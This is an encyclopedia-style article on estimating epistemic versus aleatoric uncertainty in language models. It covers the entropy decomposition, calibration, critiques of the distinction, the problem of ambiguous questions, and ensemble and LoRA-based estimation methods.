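# Epistemic uncertainty estimation in language models

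## Two reasons for a language model to be unsure

Epistemic uncertainty estimation is the attempt to measure how much of a model's uncertainty comes from gaps in what it has learned. A language model is a program that produces text, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can be unsure of an answer because it lacks knowledge. For example, if its training text held only a line or two about a minor medieval bishop, it has little basis for naming his birthplace. It can also be unsure when there is nothing further to learn, as when a user asks how the next toss of a fair coin will land, or asks for a cat's name, a request with thousands of good replies.

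*Epistemic* uncertainty comes from information the model lacks, and supplying that information could remove it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty, from the Latin word for dice, would remain even if the model had all the relevant information, because the outcome is random or several answers are right. *Total uncertainty* is the spread of the model's final predictions and includes both kinds.

The distinction came from risk analysis and reached deep learning around 2017, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) recounts. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), a widely cited introduction, illustrates it with two questions that have the same possible answers: whether a tossed coin will show heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who doesn't know Swahili might reasonably give each answer a 50% probability in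 both cases. Looking in a dictionary would remove the uncertainty about *kichwa*, which means head, but not the uncertainty about the coin.

### From a distribution over tokens to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), an example model given the prompt "So long and thanks for" assigns *all* a probability of 0.44, *the* 0.33, *your* 0.15 and *that* 0.08. To write text, the system draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again. This random drawing, called sampling, is why the same question can get different answers.

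The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. If a model asked who wrote *The Origin of Species* assigns probability 0.9 to "Charles" and 0.95 to "Darwin" after "Charles", then "Charles Darwin" has probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.

The usual measure of how spread out a distribution is, whether over tokens or over whole answers, is its *entropy*:

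$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\,\log_2 p(y)$$

Here $y$ runs over the possible outcomes, and the base-2 logarithm gives entropy in bits. An outcome that is certain has entropy 0, a fair coin has 1 bit, and four equally likely tokens have 2 bits. The four probabilities after "So long and thanks for" have an entropy of 1.75 bits, not far from the 2 bits of an even spread.

High entropy does not show why a model's probability is spread over many replies. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, give the example of a user who asks a model about digit 5641 of π. The model may give the reply "That is 7" a low probability because it has not learned the digit, so "That is 4" seems about as likely. It may also give that reply a low probability because many other replies are acceptable, such as a remark that the digit is odd. The probability of "That is 7" could be the same in both cases.

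Different wordings of the same answer also add a good deal of spread to a model's token probabilities. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) points out that a model splitting its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" is not uncertain in any way that matters to the person asking. Under the definitions above, this uncertainty is aleatoric, since both sentences are right. So an uncertainty measure computed directly from token probabilities can be large for a question that the model answers correctly every time. More generally, the entropy of the next-token distribution measures how spread out the candidates are, but does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty (*Kernel Token Contradiction*, 2026).

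Analyzing the same distribution more closely does not help much, because it does not contain the missing information. Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain that ordinary training of a neural network yields probabilities but no indication of how far to trust them.

### Sure of 50%, or unsure of 20%

In an example that Hüllermeier and Waegeman borrow from Kull and Flach, a weather forecaster can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%. On another day, the same forecaster can put the chance at 20% but be very unsure of that figure for lack of data. The 50% expresses aleatoric uncertainty about the rain, while the doubt about the 20% is epistemic because it concerns the probability itself.

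One number per outcome cannot hold both of these, so the standard treatment works with many models at once. Take a collection of plausible models, meaning models that all fit the training data reasonably well, and give each a weight according to how plausible it is. (Obtaining such a collection for a network with billions of parameters is hard, and most practical methods are attempts to approximate one.) Write $p_\theta(y)$ for the probability that model $\theta$ gives to outcome $y$, and $w_\theta$ for the weight of that model, with the weights adding up to 1. The final prediction is the weighted average:

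$$\bar p(y) = \sum_\theta w_\theta\, p_\theta(y)$$

Averaging removes this distinction. Suppose one person knows a coin is fair, and another knows nothing about the coin and considers every possible bias equally plausible. Hüllermeier and Waegeman calculate that averaging over the possible biases gives both people a probability of one half for heads.

The entropy decomposition separates the two kinds of uncertainty by using each model's prediction before averaging. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction, $H(\bar p)$. If we assume that a single model is right, any entropy left in its prediction comes from randomness in the outcome itself, under that model. The aleatoric part is the average of this entropy over all the models, $\sum_\theta w_\theta H(p_\theta)$.

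For the epistemic part, measure how far each model's prediction lies from the average prediction. The standard distance for this purpose is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over outcomes of $p_\theta(y)\log_2\frac{p_\theta(y)}{\bar p(y)}$. Averaged over the models, it is

$$\sum_\theta w_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y)\log_2 p_\theta(y)\;-\;\sum_y \Big(\sum_\theta w_\theta\, p_\theta(y)\Big)\log_2 \bar p(y)$$

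The left-hand term is minus the average entropy of the individual models. In the right-hand term, the expression in large brackets is just $\bar p(y)$, so that term, with its minus sign, equals $H(\bar p)$. The average distance is therefore $H(\bar p) - \sum_\theta w_\theta H(p_\theta)$, and rearranging gives

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\sum_\theta w_\theta H(p_\theta)}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_\theta w_\theta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, \bar p)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

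The epistemic part is the *mutual-information term*. The name comes from information theory, where mutual information measures how much one expects to learn about which model is right by seeing the outcome. The term is never negative, and it is zero only when every plausible model makes the same prediction, in which case the outcome gives no evidence for one model over another.

Take rain tomorrow as the outcome. The table gives the result, in bits, for four collections of plausible models.

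| Chance of rain in the plausible models | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in all of them | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 in half, 0.95 in half | 0.5 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0 in half, 1 in half | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.05 in half, 0.35 in half | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.11 |

When all the models give 0.5, each prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and so does the average prediction, so the epistemic part is zero. When half give 0.05 and half give 0.95, the average is still 0.5 and the total is still 1 bit. But each model's prediction is nearly certain, with an entropy of only 0.29 bits, and the remaining 0.71 bits come from the disagreement between the two halves.

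The forecaster who is unsure of a 20% estimate (bottom row) has lower total uncertainty than the forecaster who is sure of 50% (top row). Anyone who ranked the two forecasts by total uncertainty would wrongly conclude that the well-informed forecaster knew less.

Arithmetic also shows that the epistemic part is removable. Suppose it rains, and the next day has the same unknown chance of rain. If all the plausible models gave 0.5, the forecast for the next day is still 0.5. If they were split between 0.05 and 0.95, the rain raises the combined weight of the models that gave 0.95 from 0.5 to 0.95, and the new forecast is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.9. The total uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.45 while the aleatoric part stays at 0.29, so one observation has removed most of the epistemic part.

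All of this assumes that a collection of models is available, which is a serious assumption for large language models. Kuhn and colleagues describe the mutual-information term as hard to estimate for very large models, and *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) states that no tractable estimator exists at that scale. Researchers also disagree about the split itself, which Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call a modelling convention and not a property of the data.

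### Calibration

A more familiar way to judge a model's probabilities is to compare them with what happens. A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes as the gap between average confidence and accuracy within each bin of similarly confident predictions, averaged across the bins. A bin with 80% average confidence and 70% accuracy has a gap of ten points.

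Language models can be surprisingly well calibrated without any special training for it. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They tested models from several families, with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. Base models, which have only had the initial training to predict text, were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Nakkiran and colleagues propose that training corrects miscalibration because doing so improves text prediction. For example, a model that is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70% could predict text better simply by lowering that confidence. Training tends to find such improvements whenever the model can easily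 learn them. They have proved parts of this argument and tested its predictions, but the full argument is still a conjecture.

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain every day for 1,000 days in each of two towns. In the first town, the true chance is 50% every day, so it rains on about 500 days. In the second, the true chance is 5% on 500 of the days and 95% on the other 500, but the forecaster has no barometer and cannot tell which days are which. It rains there on about 25 of the drier days and 475 of the wetter ones, which is also about 500 in total. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated in both towns, but a barometer would remove most of the uncertainty in the second town and none in the first.

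*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) makes the same point with X-rays. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that a broken bone needs a cast. The scans that get this prediction may all be genuinely ambiguous, or half may clearly show a bone that needs a cast and half one that doesn't, with the model unable to tell which are which. Half of the patients end up in a cast in both cases, so the prediction is calibrated in both, and ordinary calibration therefore guarantees something only about total uncertainty.

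According to Ahdritz and colleagues, more data would not help if each scan appears only once, with a single verdict. A second, independent verdict on each scan would help, because two doctors will disagree half the time on a truly ambiguous scan but agree on a clear one.

In *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) express this as variance, which some methods use instead of entropy. For an event with average probability $m$, the total variance is $m(1-m)$, which is 0.25 in both of the rainy towns. In the town where every day has a true chance of 50%, all of it is aleatoric. In the town where the days are mixed, the aleatoric part is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. The other 0.2025 is the variance of the true chance from day to day, which remains because the forecaster doesn't know each day's true chance.

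### Training on human judgements

People rarely use base models. A base model continues text, which may not answer a question helpfully, so developers train it further on examples of instructions with good responses and then, in most cases, on human judgements. This last step is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. The RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* explains that the method exists because many goals are easy for people to judge but hard to write as an exact formula. For example, most people can say which of two explanations is clearer, though few could define a clear explanation.

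In the common version, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a separate *reward model* to give higher scores to answers people would prefer. The language model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model towards answers with higher scores. The reward model is needed because this process takes millions of answers, more than people could judge.

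Further training can damage a model's calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction tuning by reinforcement learning systematically broke the calibration that base models had. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) cites earlier work in which training on human feedback collapsed a model's distribution onto fewer answers. Training with rewards based on checking answers, rather than on human preferences, has a similar effect. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) points out that a reward that depends only on whether the answer is right ignores confidence. The training therefore never penalises a confident mistake more than a hesitant one.

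The reward model is also a learned model, with its own uncertainty. If it gives two answers the same score, it predicts that people would split evenly between them. That may be correct because the choice is a matter of taste, or the reward model may have been trained on hardly any comparisons of similar answers, and a few hundred more would show a clear preference. The two scores are equal in both cases, but there is much reason to worry that the language model is learning from inaccurate scores only when comparisons are scarce.

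### Where the source of the uncertainty might matter

Separating the two kinds may be unnecessary. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report an argument, often made by Bayesian statisticians, that the source of uncertainty is irrelevant to an agent that must decide now. Suppose carrying an umbrella has a loss of 1 and getting wet has a loss of 3. At a 50% chance of rain, going without an umbrella has an expected loss of 1.5, so carrying one is better. If the 50% is the average of two models' predictions, 5% and 95%, the expected loss is the average of 0.15 and 2.85, which is also 1.5. This holds for any set of losses, because the expected loss depends on the models only through their average prediction.

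The argument is weaker when the agent can do something other than decide immediately. Suppose the walker can consult a barometer that reveals whether the chance of rain is 5% or 95%. On a 5% day the walker leaves the umbrella at home, with an expected loss of 0.15, and on a 95% day carries it, with a loss of 1. The average is 0.575 instead of 1, so the reading lowers the expected loss by 0.425. When the chance is known to be 50%, no such reading is available. Hüllermeier and Waegeman mention that the distinction may be useful when an agent can refuse a decision, delay it, or act to reduce the uncertainty.

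Language models are claimed to need a separate estimate of epistemic uncertainty in four areas, because total uncertainty would not be enough even if it were well calibrated. The first is *abstention*, declining to answer or act because the risk of error is too high. A model should abstain when it lacks the knowledge, but not merely because a question has many good answers. The second is *exploration*, choosing actions or queries for the information they bring as well as their expected reward, which looks pointless where there is nothing left to learn. The third is safety. Johnson and colleagues present knowledge of what a model does not know as important for avoiding both invented answers and unsafe actions, and a language model in training might likewise need to avoid answers that its reward model has no basis for scoring. The fourth is communication, since a person who hears "50%" from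 a model may want to know whether to look for a better source or to accept that nobody can say.

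## Whether the distinction holds up

The four uses assume that epistemic uncertainty is a definite quantity that someone could estimate. Researchers define it in several ways, and Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that popular definitions contradict each other even in toy examples.

One definition of epistemic uncertainty is the number of models that remain plausible given the training data. Another is how much those models disagree in their predictions, which the mutual-information term measures. Some researchers define it as distance from the training data, so a question unlike anything in training gets a high value. Others define it as the remainder after subtracting an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty from an estimate of total uncertainty.

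The quantities these definitions describe usually rise and fall together. When a learner has seen little data, many models are plausible, those models disagree, and few training examples lie near any given question. More data tends to reduce uncertainty under every definition, so the choice of definition can look unimportant.

### A learner with two hypotheses left

Kirchhof and colleagues describe a learner that must predict a yes-or-no outcome and has ruled out all but two models. One model gives "yes" a probability of 0 and the other a probability of 1. For example, someone might know that both faces of a coin are the same, but not whether they are heads or tails.

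The two models disagree as much as possible, so the mutual-information term is at its maximum of 1 bit. But the learner began with every possible bias of the coin and has narrowed them down to two, so its epistemic uncertainty is close to the minimum by the counting definition. Kirchhof and colleagues attribute this definition to *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022), whose axioms require epistemic uncertainty to fall as the set of possible models shrinks.

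Like this learner, one that knows nothing about its coin and finds every bias equally plausible has an average prediction of 50% and a total uncertainty of 1 bit. The average entropy over all the possible biases is about 0.72 bits, which leaves only 0.28 bits for the mutual-information term.

| Definition | Two opposite hypotheses | Every bias equally plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Number of plausible models | Close to minimal | Maximal |
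| Disagreement (mutual-information term) | 1 bit, the maximum | 0.28 bits |
| Distance from training data | Depends on the data nearby | Depends on the data nearby |
| Total minus aleatoric | Depends on the aleatoric estimate | Depends on the aleatoric estimate |

The mutual-information term is more than three times as large for the learner that has nearly identified its coin as for the one with no information about its coin. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that the term measures divergence rather than ignorance.

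The mutual-information term measures how much the next toss would reveal about the coin. If the coin has two identical faces, one toss shows whether they are heads or tails. If every bias is equally plausible, a single head only raises the forecast from 1/2 to 2/3, and pinning down the bias could take hundreds of tosses. The mutual-information term is therefore useful for choosing what to observe next, but the number of tosses needed might be a better measure of how much remains to be learned.

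The aleatoric estimate is no more reliable. The figure of 0.72 bits is an average over the learner's distribution of possible coins, and the actual coin's entropy could be anywhere from 0 to 1 bit. Until the learner has seen enough flips to estimate the coin's bias, it cannot estimate the entropy reliably either. The epistemic estimate is the total uncertainty minus the aleatoric estimate, so an error in the aleatoric estimate makes the epistemic one wrong too. In practice, estimates of the two parts are often almost perfectly correlated.

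Researchers also disagree about what counts as aleatoric. Suppose a learner can only fit straight lines, but the true relationship is a curve. Even with unlimited data, the best line will make errors. Some researchers call these errors aleatoric because more data would not remove them, while others call them epistemic because a more flexible model would. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that the choice matters in practice, because someone who considers the errors irreducible may never try a better model. Large neural networks still have uncertainty from too little data, but this problem is smaller for them because they are so flexible. Hüllermeier and Waegeman think that for such networks, the error from choosing too simple a kind of model essentially disappears.

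### More data of the wrong kind

A common definition of epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty that more data would remove. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that this definition is inconsistent with the mutual-information term.

Young's proof uses two regions of possible inputs. All the training data come from the training region, but the label to be predicted is in the query region. A hidden bit, $J$, is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Labels in the training region are independent tosses of a fair coin, whatever the value of $J$, while every label in the query region equals $J$. The query label is therefore fixed but unknown, and no amount of training data gives any information about it.

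Before any data arrive, there are two equally plausible models of the query region. One predicts 0 with certainty and the other predicts 1 with certainty, so the mutual-information term is 1 bit, or $\log 2$ in the natural units that Young uses. Now suppose $n$ labels arrive from the training region. Any particular sequence of $n$ fair tosses has probability $2^{-n}$, whether $J$ is 0 or 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $J$ is 1 becomes

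$$P(J=1\mid \text{data}) = \frac{\tfrac12\cdot 2^{-n}}{\tfrac12\cdot 2^{-n}+\tfrac12\cdot 2^{-n}} = \tfrac12$$

which is where it started. The mutual-information term therefore stays at $\log 2$ however large $n$ becomes. But a single label from the query region reveals $J$ and reduces the term to zero.

If epistemic uncertainty is defined as the mutual-information term, all of this uncertainty is epistemic and the aleatoric part is zero, since anyone who knew $J$ could predict the label perfectly. If epistemic uncertainty is defined as the part that vanishes with more training data, none of this uncertainty is epistemic. With only two categories, it would then have to be aleatoric, which contradicts the aleatoric part being zero, so no classification can satisfy both definitions in every case.

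The example is extreme, but its main features remain when Young relaxes it. If labels in the query region match $J$ only 90% of the time, the mutual-information term starts at 0.53 bits, and labels from the training region still leave it unchanged. Ten labels from the query region reduce it to below 0.01 bits on average. Young also lets a small share of the training data come from the query region. More training data then eventually removes the uncertainty, but the amount needed is inversely proportional to that share. If the share is one in a million, Young's bound implies that 780,000 training examples would still leave at least a quarter of the original uncertainty. This case seems more relevant to language models, because their training text covers many subjects, some of them very thinly.

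Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on the data one is able to collect, and divides uncertainty into three parts:

- *Aleatoric* uncertainty remains even when the hidden facts are known.
- *Sample-reducible* epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more data from the same source. If some web pages give the medieval bishop's birthplace, training on more of the web would probably help.
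- *Mechanism-reducible* epistemic uncertainty shrinks only with data from a different source. If the only record of the birthplace is in an archive that nobody has scanned, more web pages are useless, but one visit to the archive would settle the question.

A developer cannot determine from a single epistemic score whether to collect more data or different data. Calibration tests don't help either. Young notes that a predictor that always outputs 50% in this example passes all of them. Young also proves that disagreement within an ensemble can vanish while this uncertainty remains.

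New data can even increase the mutual-information term. Suppose two fair coins are tossed and hidden, one under a cup and the other in a box, and the task is to predict the coin under the cup. Opening the box would not help, so the mutual information between the two coins is zero. Then someone announces whether the coins match. The total uncertainty about the coin under the cup is still 1 bit, but opening the box would now remove all of it. If $J$ is the coin in the box, the announcement has turned 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty into 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty.

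An obvious reply to Young is that few people mean "reducible by more training data" literally, and that they mean only that there is some data that would reduce the uncertainty. Young accepts that this removes the contradiction, but only by making reducibility depend on which data one is allowed to collect. Young adds that researchers still use the literal definition in practice, whatever they say they believe. Some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data of the same kind, and some researchers test an estimate by checking that it falls as the training set grows.

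Both points seem right. The theorem does not affect the broader definition of epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that the right information could remove. But it shows that "the right information" is essential to that definition, and that an estimate can be correct even if it does not fall as training data accumulate.

### Labels that depend on the modeller

Engineers reached a similar conclusion earlier. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller thinks they could reduce it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatoric otherwise. The same uncertainty can therefore be epistemic in one model and aleatoric in another.

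Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes that overlap when the learner sees only one feature. Sorting two species of fish by length would be such a case if many fish of both species were about 40 cm long. The uncertainty about a 40 cm fish would be aleatoric, because measuring the length of more fish would not separate the species. If the learner also records weight, the species may separate completely. But a model with two features needs more data to fit, so adding a feature tends to reduce aleatoric uncertainty and increase epistemic uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating both kinds together, likewise defines aleatoric uncertainty as what more data of the same kind cannot reduce, and accepts that new features can reduce it.

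The argument applies even to a die roll, the standard example of chance. A die follows the laws of mechanics, so someone who knew enough about the throw could predict how it will land. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) treats the roll as aleatoric only relative to models that leave out this detail, but adds that the argument has limits in fundamental physics, where some randomness is part of the theory itself. Such randomness is aleatoric for everybody, but few of the questions people ask language models involve it. For most questions, the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is what *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) describes as a decision about where to stop refining the model.

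Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen defend the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty partly because epistemic uncertainty can make separate events depend on each other. Suppose a plant has a main pump and a backup, each with a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent accidents, both pumps fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the 10% instead reflects uncertainty about whether their shared design has a flaw that makes every such pump fail, both fail with probability 10%. The uncertainty about either pump alone is the same in both cases, but the backup is much less useful in the second.

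The same reasoning applies to a language model that gives thousands of people the same doubtful answer. If the model is 90% confident in a single fact, either everyone gets a right answer or everyone gets a wrong one. If it is 90% confident in each of a thousand unrelated predictions, about a hundred will probably be wrong. Total uncertainty, measured one answer at a time, is the same in both cases.

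### Starting from a decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, propose replacing the two categories. They think two words cannot cover everything researchers use them for, including a model's uncertainty, the effect of more data on it, the model's accuracy and the noise in the data. They start instead with a decision and a loss for each possible result, and define uncertainty as the loss a person expects after choosing the best available action, given their current beliefs.

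This definition includes the usual measures as special cases. If the task is to guess a number and the loss is squared error, the best guess is the mean and its expected loss is the variance. If the task is to state probabilities and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, the lowest expected loss is the entropy.

The reducible part is the amount by which new data would lower this loss on average:

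$$\text{reducible} = h(\text{beliefs now}) - \mathbb{E}\big[h(\text{beliefs after the new data})\big]$$

Here $h$ is the expected loss of the best action, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data that might arrive. For a full split into reducible and irreducible parts, Bickford Smith and colleagues let the amount of new data grow without limit. For the walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella, the barometer lowers the expected loss by 0.425, which is the reducible part.

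Now suppose the umbrella is so light that carrying it has a loss of only 0.1. The walker should take it even on a day with a 5% chance of rain, because going without it would have an expected loss of 0.15. The barometer can no longer change the decision, so the reducible part is zero. The mutual-information term is still 0.71 bits, since the two forecasts differ as much as before. A large mutual-information term therefore does not show that removing the uncertainty would be useful.

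The reducible part of the uncertainty depends on the loss, how the data are collected, and how the learner updates its beliefs. The mutual-information term assumes ideal Bayesian updating, but a real network may learn less from new data or even become more uncertain.

Bickford Smith and colleagues regard the mutual-information term as an estimate, sometimes a very inaccurate one, of how much unlimited data would reduce a model's uncertainty. For example, the term is 0.28 bits for the learner that finds every bias of its coin equally plausible. Unlimited tosses would remove none of the learner's one bit of uncertainty if the coin is fair, and all of it if the coin has two heads. The 0.28 bits is an average over coins that the learner cannot yet tell apart. In simulations with simple models, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that the estimate improved as data accumulated but was poor when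 data were scarce, which is when people most want an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

The mutual-information term is still useful for choosing training data. In the experiments they discuss, using it to select examples to label worked better than using total entropy, even though total entropy was often the better estimate of the long-run reduction in uncertainty. Their explanation is that the term tracks how much the next few observations will reveal about the model's parameters, and systems that choose their own training data usually pick only a few examples at a time.

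The decision-based definition is the most precise of those considered here, but it requires the most information. A developer who builds a system for one task can specify a loss function. But a general chatbot may get the same medical question from a student revising for an exam and a patient deciding whether to go to hospital, and the loss from a wrong answer is very different for each.

### Questions that could mean two things

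The dependence on available information is especially clear in language. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of a user who asks, without naming a country, when the first Harry Potter film came out. They cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, are ambiguous in this or a similar way.

The uncertainty about which country the user means looks aleatoric, because the words typed so far do not settle it and no amount of training would change that. It also looks epistemic, because a chatbot can ask. In the fish example, one could reply that adding weight created a new problem with a different kind of input. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that this reply is less convincing for a chatbot, because its input is text both before and after the user clarifies.

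Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, resolve this by defining epistemic uncertainty as whatever the available experiments can reduce. An experiment can be a question to the user, a document search or a change to the prompt. The uncertainty about an answer $Y$ to a question $x$ that a clarification $c$ could remove is

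$$H[P(Y\mid x)] - \mathbb{E}_{c}\,H[P(Y\mid x,c)]$$

This is the formula for the mutual-information term with possible clarifications in place of plausible models.

Suppose the user is equally likely to mean either of two countries, and the model has narrowed the release date in each country to two equally likely days. If all four dates are different, the total uncertainty is 2 bits. Asking which country the user means leaves two possible dates, or 1 bit. Looking up the release dates without asking also leaves two, one for each country. Doing both leaves one date and no uncertainty. If the model can neither ask nor search, it cannot reduce the uncertainty below 2 bits.

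Without a definition like this, researchers can give the same quantity opposite names. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues discuss a 2024 method by Hou and colleagues that calculates how much clarifying a question reduces uncertainty. Hou and colleagues call this reduction aleatoric because they attribute it to the data, yet the method is meant to find questions that the user should clarify. The mistake is only in the name, since the measurement is useful and detects ambiguous questions better than total uncertainty does.

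Asking the user for missing information does not always work. Kirchhof and colleagues note that the user may not know it either. Some requests also have many good answers without being ambiguous. A user who wants a name for a cat usually has no particular name in mind, so a follow-up question might narrow the choice but would not uncover a right answer.

In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) consider the division into aleatoric and epistemic too crude for language models and instead sort uncertainty by its source: the input, the model's parameters, the distribution over tokens, or the random sampling that turns this distribution into text. This helps with finding faults, but it leaves open which uncertainty can be reduced. For example, uncertainty from an ambiguous input is reducible if the user is there to answer a question, but not if the model is working through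 old emails whose senders nobody can reach.

### What remains of the distinction

Bickford Smith and colleagues would replace the two categories. Kirchhof and colleagues also criticize them, but accept that the terms convey a method's rough purpose and that the distinction still matters during training, especially for choosing which examples to label. In an earlier version of their argument, *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, they say they do not want to abolish the terms. They ask researchers who use them to define exactly what they mean and what the estimate is for.

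The definition that survives these objections is relative. Epistemic uncertainty is the part of the uncertainty that obtainable information would remove. The definition is incomplete until someone specifies that information, whether it is more training text, a search, expert labels or a reply from the user. People who agree on the information should then divide the uncertainty in the same way, just as people who agree on what to measure speed against should get the same figure. Uncertainty about Young's hidden bit is epistemic only for someone who can get a label from the query region, and is otherwise irreducible. The mutual-information term estimates the epistemic part on the assumption that the obtainable information would identify the right model among the plausible ones.

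One weakness of a relative definition is that people cannot list sources of information they have not thought of. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires someone to propose each source of uncertainty in advance. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* adds a third category for cases where the question itself may use the wrong concepts, so that better answers to it would not help. Uncertainty that looks irreducible may therefore be reducible in ways nobody has found yet, and a low epistemic estimate is weak evidence that nothing is left to learn.

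## Measuring ignorance by disagreement between models

Computing the mutual-information term requires a collection of plausible models, and the most direct way to get one is to train several. Suppose five networks learn from the same text but start from different random weights. If thousands of pages mention that Paris is the capital of France, every network that fits the text well will give that answer. If only a line or two mentions the medieval bishop, many birthplaces are consistent with the text, and each network's answer will depend on chance details of its training. The networks should therefore disagree when the data don't determine the answer, and agree otherwise.

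When a question has one right answer, conflicting replies cannot all be correct, so disagreement is good evidence that some of the models don't know the answer. Agreement is weaker evidence that they do know it, because every model in the ensemble could have learned the same mistake. This is called a *shared error*, and it causes no disagreement.

### Several networks, or several fine-tunings of one

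Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) introduced the standard method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They train five networks on the full dataset, each with its own random starting weights and ordering of the examples, and average the predicted probabilities. An older approach trains each network on a random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and in their tests this made the predictions worse. Their ensembles were at least as well calibrated as the approximate Bayesian networks of the time, and less confident on inputs from unfamiliar datasets.

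Training, storing and running five networks takes five times the computing resources of one. Dropout needs only one network. It randomly switches off parts of the network on each run and treats the variation between runs as uncertainty. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proves that this variation is the same whether the network trains on a set of observations once or on a thousand copies of it. A thousand repeated observations should leave a learner much less ignorant than one, so dropout can be a poor measure of ignorance.

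For language models, even five copies are usually too many. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, point out that five large models will not fit in memory in many settings. They keep one pretrained model and fine-tune it several times, meaning that they train it further on a smaller dataset, using *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA). This technique freezes a layer's weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction to it:

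$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If the layer has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, $W_0$ contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, $B$ is 4,096 × 8 and $A$ is 8 × 4,096, so together they have 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. Ten of these corrections, called adapters, therefore take up little space. Wang and colleagues found that averaging over an ensemble of adapters consistently improved accuracy and uncertainty estimates. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) applies the same idea to Mistral-7B and tracks entropy measures during fine-tuning to compare how difficult three sets of multiple-choice questions are for the model.

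The members of such an ensemble start from the same pretrained weights, so their disagreement mainly reflects what the fine-tuning data don't determine. If the pretraining text gave the wrong birthplace for the bishop, every member starts with that mistake, and fine-tuning on unrelated questions is unlikely to correct it.

### Distributions over adapters

Bayesian low-rank adaptation learns a probability distribution over adapter weights and draws adapters from it, instead of training each one separately. The main difficulty is deciding how wide the distribution should be. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, compare several approaches:

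- *BLoB* learns a mean and a variance for every weight in $A$.
- *ScalaBL* learns them for only $r$ numbers placed between $B$ and $A$, where $r$ is the rank.
- *Laplace-LoRA* starts from a trained adapter and measures how sharply the training loss rises as the weights change. Directions in which it hardly rises get a wide spread.
- *Training-free Bayesianization* adds as much noise as it can to a trained adapter without reducing performance on a reference dataset by more than a set tolerance. The amount of disagreement therefore depends on the tolerance the developer chooses.

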